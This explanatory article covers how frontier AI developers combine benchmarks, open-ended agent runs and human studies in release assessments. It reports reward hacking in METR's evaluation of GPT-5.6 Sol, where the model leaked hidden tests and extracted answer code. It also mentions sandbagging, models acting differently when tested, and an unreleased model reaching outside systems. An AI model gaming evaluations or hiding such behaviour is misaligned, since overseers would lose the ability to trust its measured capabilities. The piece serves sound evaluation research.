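# Combining Automated, Open-Ended and Human-in-the-Loop Capability Evaluations for a Frontier Model Release

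## What a release assessment decides and what kinds of test it uses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest available when its developer builds it. Before putting one on the market, the developer carries out a release assessment, the whole process of deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, usually publish a new model with a system card, a document that describes the tests, safeguards and release decision.

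Most of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. They range from multiple-choice quizzes that a script marks in minutes to experiments in which volunteers attempt technical work with a model's help. No single test is enough, so a developer chooses a set of tests, called an evaluation portfolio, and interprets the results together. Developers worry most about a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, carry out sophisticated hacking, and automate AI research.

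### The decision

The tests are meant to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or other measures become necessary. The developer writes these thresholds down before testing. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, ties each threshold to a threat scenario. A threshold must therefore be more specific than skill in biology, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

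The consequences of reaching a capability threshold depend on its level. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI treated all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement, and chose safeguards based on those classifications.

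In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. It paused the run partly because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing.

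A developer may still be able to release a model that reaches a threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if it was far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Models in between are harder to decide on because they are too close to the threshold to approve without further scrutiny.

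The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A developer that wrongly answers "yes" burdens its users with unnecessary safeguards, while one that wrongly answers "no" releases a dangerous ability without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, gives this difference as the reason developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing.

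### What a capability evaluation measures

A developer needs to know more than what a model can do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates a model's abilities from what it tends to do by default, and both of these from whether safety measures hold when the model itself works against them. The paper's example is a model that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. Detecting both facts requires separate tests of ability and default behavior. Developers also test safeguards against human misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but a strong result there doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the filter.

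A capability score depends heavily on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out a model's full ability. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on realistic office work. They found that a better prompt, which told GPT-5 to inspect its files before handing them in, raised its win rate with human graders by 5 percentage points and cut the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low (*Responsible Scaling Policy* change history, 2026).

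Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 30. If it had answered every question, it might have scored anywhere from 55 to 85. To find out, developers test a helpful-only version, a copy of the model without the trained refusals. The Frontier Model Forum calls these low-refusal models and supports using them because people with few resources can often get around refusals through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safety training) or light retraining. A score lowered by refusals would therefore understate what these people could get the model to do.

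Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Many cybersecurity evaluations are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player searches a deliberately flawed system for a hidden string of text. They cover only part of what a real attack involves, so a high score may overstate the threat. Tests can also understate ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an AI agent that can do a job may fail the test because it ran into a CAPTCHA.

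Reliability, as a property of a test, means that repeating the test gives much the same result. If a biology score jumps when the testers reword the questions, the test is partly measuring the wording. (Whether the model itself performs reliably is a separate matter, which comes up below.)

### Two questions about any test

How open a task is and who judges the result are separate properties of an evaluation, although automated benchmarks and open-ended human evaluations are commonly described as two ends of a single scale. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two properties apart. It calls a task closed-ended when the model picks from given options and open-ended when the model has to produce something new. For a release assessment, it is more useful to distinguish tasks by whether a complete answer key exists, because that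 determines who can mark them. An open-ended task, in this sense, has many acceptable outcomes and no complete key.

The judge may be code, another AI model (a model judge) or an expert. Automated scoring uses code or a model judge. An evaluation is human-in-the-loop if people grade the output, probe the model or work with it.

Most of the tests named in the grid below come from *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes how Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scores models. The two cells marked "design" describe a type of study rather than a particular test.

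| | Code | Model judge | Expert grader | Person working with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer key** | MMMU-Pro: ten-option questions; a script extracts the chosen option | HLE-Diamond: 1,000 hard questions; a model checks each written answer against the key | Design: specialists mark short written answers against a key | Design: novices answer a fixed set of questions with and without the model |
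| **Open-ended** | Terminal-Bench: jobs at a computer's command line; a suite of tests checks the result | GDPval-AA: office work; model judges compare two submissions | GDPval: the same office work; professionals compare submissions | iPhone app: an agent builds and publishes an app; researchers step in when it gets stuck |

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model, can fall almost anywhere in this grid. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a benchmark whose tasks don't prescribe how to reach a solution. The expert cell in the top row is the least useful because once an answer key exists, a person adds little beyond checking the key or the model judge.

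Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model to find out how far it could help with a harmful task, belongs in both of the right-hand columns because the specialist both works with the model and judges its output. The last column also includes the uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Carro and colleagues exclude from their framework studies that treat AI assistance as an intervention on human subjects, reasoning that these measure real-world impact. But a developer can hardly leave out uplift trials, since several thresholds concern what a person could do with the model's help.

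GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, contains tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with 14 years of experience on average. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled results, one by a human professional and one or more by models. Each comparison took over an hour. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

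That is slow and expensive, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that GDPval results are now commonly reported through GDPval-AA, in which AI models do the grading. Artificial Analysis uses the same 220 tasks and a panel of three model judges, one of which decides each comparison. GDPval-AA also compares models' work with that of other models instead of human professionals. The company converts the wins and losses into ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. On the late-2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 (±26), ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 (±25). These ratings don't show whether an accountant would prefer the model's spreadsheet to a colleague's, which is what GDPval was designed to measure.

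Human and automated judges are also not interchangeable. OpenAI's experimental grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That gap is larger than it looks, because the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend the human experts.

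### Three kinds of assessment

A developer still has to use the scores to reach a conclusion about risk. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three ways to do this, each based on different assumptions.

A relative capability assessment compares the new model with a previously assessed one, to support the claim that the new model is acceptable because the earlier one was. The new model must either be broadly less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards, or be about as capable as a model that certain safeguards made safe and have the same safeguards. Benchmarks are usually enough for this comparison, so it takes the least work of the options. Its conclusion depends on the earlier assessment being correct.

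In a bottleneck assessment, domain experts first name an ability whose absence currently stops people from causing severe harm, such as hands-on laboratory skill among novices. Testers then check whether the model supplies it. If it does not, the developer can claim that an essential obstacle would remain even if the model were widely available. Testers use benchmarks, red teaming and sometimes controlled trials, and often measure the results against expert performance. The main weakness of this method is that the experts may overlook an ability that matters. In the Forum's own example, a model that fails at inventing new threats might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

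In a threat simulation assessment, testers run a substantial part of the scenario from end to end instead of using that list, with safe stand-ins for the dangerous steps. For instance, they might give novices a long technical task with and without the model, or let a model look for weaknesses in an isolated network. The result is direct evidence of how far the model would enable the scenario. Testers can also use it to estimate the size of the effect, which is hard to do with the other two kinds of assessment.

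Threat simulation is the most realistic of the three, but it has biases in both directions. Organizers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so the task is easier than in real life. But a small trial may miss a real effect in the statistical noise. The Forum adds that these studies cost so much that it may make more sense to run them periodically, to assess the state of AI as a whole, than for every release.

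### Four claims and the evidence for each

"The model can do X" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A single well-documented success is enough to show that a model can do something at least once. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person. No number of failed runs would change the fact that this is possible. For some thresholds, one success is what matters, because an attacker can try again. But this holds only if the attacker can recognize success. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked, but a novice with ten conflicting sets of laboratory instructions doesn't know which one is right, so a model that is right one time in ten is not much use to them.

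Showing that a model does something reliably takes repeated attempts, preferably on varied tasks. A success figure is close to meaningless without the rule used to count successes, because different rules can give very different results. If a model succeeds on half its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) and a 3% chance of succeeding on all five (pass^5). Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for a test of data analysis and reports the average success rate on a single attempt for many of its other tests.

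The claim a developer would most like to make, that a model cannot do something, is also the hardest to support. Grey and Segerie stress that an evaluation can confirm that an ability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. The difficulty is partly statistical. If a model fails all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 straight failures. But running more attempts does not correct for a poor prompt, a missing tool or a model that deliberately underperforms.

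In practice developers make the weaker claim that the model fell short even when testers tried as hard as a realistic adversary would, with a margin for techniques that people may discover after release. Even this claim is getting difficult to support. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. So as not to rely on that judgment alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

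The claim that a model is no more capable than an earlier one avoids much of this, since it does not require an absolute measure of ability. Evaluators must run the same tests on both models under the same conditions, with comparable elicitation, and the tests must still be able to distinguish the two. Equal scores are very weak evidence of equal ability on a saturated benchmark, where leading models all score near the top. A new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, can also undermine the comparison, because the old tests may not measure it.

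Several releases, each only slightly stronger than the one before, may add up to a large gain over the last model that anyone examined in depth. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers therefore decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a set increase in performance or a set length of time, however far away the threshold seems.

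## Automated benchmarks and why one is not enough

Developers usually run automated benchmarks first when comparing a new model with an earlier one. A result such as 80% on 300 questions depends on the evaluator's choices and on the quality of the questions, which somebody else usually wrote.

### How a score is made

The evaluator first decides which ability to measure and picks items (single questions or tasks) that require it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to write down what each candidate benchmark is supposed to measure and to read some of its items themselves. Difficulty also matters, because an item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't show any difference between them.

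The prompt comes next, along with settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers. Whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network wants identical scoring rules for all models but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out how much each model can do.

Evaluators who adjust the prompt need to do so on items separate from the final test questions. Otherwise they will keep whichever wording happened to suit those questions, and the final score will be too high. As a starting point, the guide suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It lists tuning on the final items among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

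The evaluator then runs each item, preferably several times. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The temperature setting controls this randomness, but setting it to zero doesn't remove all the variation, because the way a provider batches requests can also change the output.

Grading by code is fast and consistent. A script extracts the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question, compares a number with the answer key, or runs tests on a program the model has written. But it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Where code can't check an answer, a model judge grades it against a written rubric, and the evaluator has to check a sample of those grades against human ones.

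The last step is to average the scores, first over the runs of each item and then over the items. As with pass@5 and pass^5, the result depends on the counting rule. If a model gets an item right on three runs out of five, the item counts as 0.6 under a plain average and as 1 under a majority rule.

### The margin of error

The usual measure of uncertainty in a score is its standard error. If a model answers a proportion p of n items correctly, then

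standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Each answer is either right or wrong, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. Averaging over n independent items divides that variance by n. If a model answers 80% of 300 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/300), or about 0.023. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 percentage points, in each direction, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from 75.5% to 84.5%.

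The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. If the evaluator uses part of the benchmark for tuning and keeps only 75 of the 300 items for the final score, the margin around 80% grows to 9 points either way.

Comparisons between models are even noisier because both scores are uncertain. Suppose an old model scores 80% and a new one 85%, each on its own set of 300 items. The margin of error on the 5-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 900 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

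Giving both models the same items makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the two disagree on 45 of the 300, with the new model right on 30 of those and the old one right on 15. The gap is again 5 points, but the items on which they agree no longer add noise, so the margin shrinks to about 4.3 points. The evaluator can now conclude that the new model is better at these questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, recommends comparing models statistically.

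All of this assumes that the items are independent. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the one passage may miss them all. When questions share a passage like this, the simple formula gives too small a margin of error.

### These items or the wider class

A developer usually cares less about the 300 questions themselves than about how the model would do on questions of that kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. They use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of items and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all the items that might have been in it.

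Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model's answers vary from run to run. Generalized accuracy is uncertain for that reason and also because the benchmark's makers could have chosen other questions.

To see the difference, take the model that scores 80%. Its total variance per answer is 0.16, and suppose that 0.10 of this comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.06 from inconsistency on the same question. The margins then depend on how the evaluator spends the runs:

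| Answers collected | Margin for these items | Margin for the wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 300 items, 1 run each | ±2.8 points | ±4.5 points |
| 300 items, 5 runs each | ±1.2 points | ±3.8 points |
| 1,500 items, 1 run each | ±1.2 points | ±2.0 points |

The last two rows use the same number of answers. Repeating the old questions makes the evaluator very sure of the model's performance on those questions but only slightly surer of its performance across the subject, so new questions are the better choice when they are available. In specialized fields they often aren't, because experts have to write them.

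The simple formula gives ±4.5 points for the first row, which is right for the wider class of items but too large for these items alone. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, makes the same point about the method in general. It adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues then tried a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical tool that other sciences use routinely and AI evaluators seldom do. In its simplest form it treats each answer as a contest between a model's ability a and a question's difficulty d, with

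log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with ability 2 would have an 82% chance on a question of difficulty 0.5 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. The analysis estimates abilities and difficulties together from everybody's answers.

They applied it to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from ordinary averaging, with narrower margins of error. The added precision requires extra assumptions about the data, which the method gives evaluators some ways to check.

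The difficulty estimates may be more useful than the narrower margins. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Such labels are therefore weak support for a claim that a model has failed "expert-level" questions.

The analysis also distinguished two tasks with similar average scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, some of the models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the table problems, where the questions differed more from one another, while more of the variation on the logic problems came from inconsistency on the same question. This matters for misuse because retrying helps an attacker far more when a model fails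 at random than when it always fails the same item.

### NIST's draft practices

A companion document, AI 800-2, covers how to run automated benchmarks from start to finish. NIST released it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version seems to have followed; the International Network's guide, which builds on AI 800-2, still linked to the draft in July.

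The draft has three groups of practices. In the first, evaluators define the objective and choose benchmarks that meet it. In the second, they design a protocol, write the code, run the tests while tracking results, and look for bugs. When designing the protocol, they weigh comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost, and how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance. In the third, they analyse and report the results, giving the uncertainty, sharing enough detail for others to examine the work, and limiting their claims to what the test supports. The draft lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

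NIST acknowledges that such benchmarks can't serve every purpose. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents argued that the draft still gave too little weight to reliability. They had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. Their combined measure of reliability covered consistency between runs, resistance to changes such as rewording, and whether an agent could tell when it was likely to fail.

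The Princeton University researchers proposed making repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from a limited set of benchmarks. But their case for repeated runs doesn't depend on the trend, because one run per item cannot show whether a model fails on the same items every time.

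### Saturation

Good statistics can't fix a benchmark that has become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 widely used text benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores approach the best level observed and evaluators can no longer reliably tell those models apart.

To measure saturation, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computed an index, exp(−R²). The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. It was at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14.

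The "nearly half" figure depends on how the saturation index accounts for benchmark size. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. For example, suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%. Treating the benchmark as 20 items gives an index of 0.95, which counts as very high saturation, while using all 400 gives 0.38, which counts as moderate. When the team recalculated the index for their own data using the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category.

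The study also tested what might keep a benchmark from saturating. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although the groups differed in age and the team treats the result cautiously. Hiding the test data made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a substantial benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than those with fixed options.

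The effect of a benchmark's age on saturation is less certain than the abstract suggests. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because the index falls as the number of items rises, even when the scores stay the same.

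A saturated benchmark isn't necessarily defective. If every leading model passes a valid test, the models can do the task, as Akhtar and colleagues note. But saturation is a problem for a release assessment because a developer can no longer cite low scores as evidence that its models lack an ability, and the benchmark can't measure how far the new model exceeds it.

### Faulty items and leaked answers

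The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100%, because some of its tasks are broken. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) used an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%.

Some instructions left out information that the answer key required, such as the sort order for a set of records. Some environments lacked a program that the task told the model to use. Other tasks had a wrong answer in the key, or tests that rejected a working program because its output lacked a final line break.

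The rate of major faults varied widely by subject. It was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 14.1% in coding. It reached 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where grading tends to be more complicated. Release assessments depend heavily on safety and alignment tests.

An AI auditor also makes mistakes. When people checked 56 of the major faults it had reported, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. If the 73% rate held across the whole collection, the share of tasks with major faults would be closer to 19% than 26%. However, the auditor also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but even 19% is far above the 6.49% of faulty items that an earlier re-annotation found in MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark.

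After Wang and colleagues removed the tasks flagged as faulty, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some models also changed places in the rankings. An auditor that reads records of failed runs might flag tasks merely because they are hard, and removing those would also raise the average. The team tested this explanation separately for its additional findings.

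Training-data contamination, by contrast, raises scores. If a benchmark's questions or answers are in the training data, the model may reproduce a memorized solution it couldn't have worked out. Even training on other questions in the same format can raise a score. The task itself can also leak the solution when the material given to the model reveals the fix. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that put the rate of solution leakage at 32.7% in SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified is drawn.

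The standard defence is to keep the items secret or to replace them continually. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose. The programme will start with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A private benchmark can become too easy as models improve, but until then it can still give a truer score than a public one, so the saturation study doesn't show that secrecy is pointless.

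One benchmark can have both problems. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also concluded that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the underlying code during training, and it stopped using the benchmark internally.

We have no reason to expect the errors from memorized answers and broken items to cancel. Suppose a model gets 240 of 300 items right, and 30 items are so broken that no correct answer can pass. If the model had memorized 45 of its right answers, it solved 195 of the 270 sound items by ability, or 72%. If it had memorized only 5, it solved 87%. The evaluator would report 80% in either case, with an interval of 75.5% to 84.5%. That interval contains neither figure because it is based on the standard error, which measures only chance variation.

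Other errors are harder to see in a total score. The International Network warns that models may look up the answers online, disable a failing test or find a solution file left in the test environment. A faulty hosting setup can instead weaken a model's performance without anyone noticing, and a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. Automation also influences what people measure, since the abilities that get benchmarks are the ones a machine can score easily.

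### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 50% time horizon

An evaluation in June 2026 showed how much a single scoring rule can change a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning text.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a human takes, not the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are over 100 coding tasks, which take a human anywhere from a few minutes to an entire day. METR fits a curve to the results that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

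The method works well when the 50% crossing point falls within the range of task lengths tested, but beyond the longest tasks it becomes very sensitive to small changes in success rates. If a model succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks and 80% of ten-hour tasks, a standard curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 78 hours. If the second figure is 85% instead, the crossing point is about 270 hours, so results on a handful of long tasks can determine the estimate.

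METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on those tasks than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

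METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the reliable range |

The lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's comparison. The highest corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it under the first rule and above it under the other two.

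Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a flaw. Counting them all as failures may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding a way into hidden files is itself a skill that matters for cybersecurity. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

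METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It added that a model's cheating rate can vary with the wording of the prompts and task instructions.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, but the judgment relied on evidence from outside METR's own test, some of it from the company being assessed.

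The terms of access also limit how far readers can rely on the conclusion. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on confidential information.

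METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly enough for people to notice. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less cheating, because that model might only have learned to hide it. A lower observed cheating rate would make the time horizon easier to calculate but harder to trust, since some cheating might have gone undetected.

### Where benchmarks work best

Even so, automated benchmarks are the cheapest tests to repeat. Once the code works, a developer can run the same items on every version of a model during training and vary the prompt to see whether the score changes. Better statistics can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a method that needs only five runs per task to produce estimates close to those from 80.

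Benchmarks are also better at comparing two models than at measuring either one, because a broken item or an overly strict grader usually lowers both scores. Contamination is the main exception, because a newer model has often trained on newer text, which may include the benchmark. The older model's published score is not a reliable basis for comparison, since it may come from a different prompt, budget or way of averaging. A second benchmark helps less when its scores rise and fall with those of the first.

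The third use is early screening, to decide which models need slower and more expensive tests. The International Network recommends automated evaluations as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark may remain useful as a coarse filter after it stops ranking the leading models reliably.

A developer can use the standard error to decide how low to set the score that triggers further testing. Suppose it wants to examine any model whose true accuracy on a 300-item benchmark is 80% or more. A trigger at 80% will miss about half of the models whose true accuracy is exactly 80%, while a trigger at 75.5% will miss only about one in 40. The lower trigger will also lead to some unnecessary testing, since a model whose true accuracy is 74% will set it off a little over a quarter of the time. The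 calculation allows only for chance, so before clearing a model on a low score, the developer still has to read the transcripts for refusals, broken items and signs that a better prompt would have changed the result.

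## What a few long open-ended runs can show

Some work takes days and depends on other people's websites, forms and decisions, so a set of questions with an answer key can't capture it. To find out whether a model can do such work, an evaluator has to let it try. Kapoor and colleagues call these tests open-world evaluations. Evaluators give an AI agent a few long, messy, realistic tasks and judge it mainly by studying what it did. The agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working from one step to the next.

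### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues classify capability evaluations along five dimensions:

- **Openness:** whether the agent works with live users, services or platforms, or in a sealed-off test environment.
- **Complexity and duration:** whether the job would take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another.
- **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough for people to inspect each one closely.
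- **Human intervention:** whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** whether the verdict comes mainly from the agent's log, the record of its actions and reasoning, or from one score over many runs.

No single dimension determines whether a project counts as an open-ended evaluation. When Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions), the agents worked in a sandbox. Kapoor and colleagues still count the project because it was one long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment. They are more doubtful about Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, which took place in a real setting but aimed mainly to fix the flaws. They would count such a project only if someone had systematically and publicly documented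 the agent's part in it.

### The best case and the average

A benchmark score is an average over many items, whereas open-world evaluations are meant to show the most an agent can do when it has enough time and money and somebody clears incidental obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want to use these evaluations as an early warning, because an ability that now appears only in favourable conditions may soon be common. The evaluations also suit thresholds that concern a determined attacker, who can keep trying.

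The gap between models can differ considerably between their best and average scores. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 long research and engineering tasks, and used code to score every result from 0 to 1. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on the average of the three runs but only 0.122 apart on the best of the three. The weaker models could often reach a good solution, but they did so less consistently.

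Some narrowing is expected with retries. If one model succeeds on 80% of attempts and another on 40%, their chances of at least one success in three are 99% and 78%, so a gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to 21. A developer should therefore decide before looking at the results whether its threshold concerns the best run or the average. The best run matters more if the developer is worried about what a persistent person could obtain, and the average matters more if it is worried about what the model would do unattended.

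### An agent publishes an iPhone app

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could get an app into Apple's App Store. The app could be simple, because they were mostly interested in the bureaucracy of publishing it. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's compliance forms and see the app through a review that often takes several days.

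The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and gave it a virtual Mac with wide permissions and accounts for GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme. The run would count as a success if the app was published. The team also recorded each human intervention, and separated those that no agent could have avoided from those that reflected this agent's limitations.

The team told the agent that it was being evaluated. It might have guessed anyway, and they argued that success demonstrates an ability whether or not the model knows about the test. That is true of successes, but a model that recognizes a test could also fail it on purpose. The team also told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, but that it could ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs without penalty.

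The team first did two dry runs and fixed several faults they exposed. These runs stopped before submission so as not to burden Apple's reviewers. Preparing the environment took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model use.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

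People intervened five times. Apple's rules or infrastructure problems caused four of the interventions, which included restarting OpenClaw after a crash, approving the public release, and dealing with Apple's block on simulated clicks in sensitive windows such as those for two-factor authentication. The fifth was needed because the agent couldn't find login details the team had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored access key and went back to monitoring the review.

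Kapoor and colleagues classify this as a failure of memory management, because the agent could log in once it had the key. That is fair if the question is whether an agent can get through Apple's process at all. But keeping track of login details is part of the ability to work unattended for ten days.

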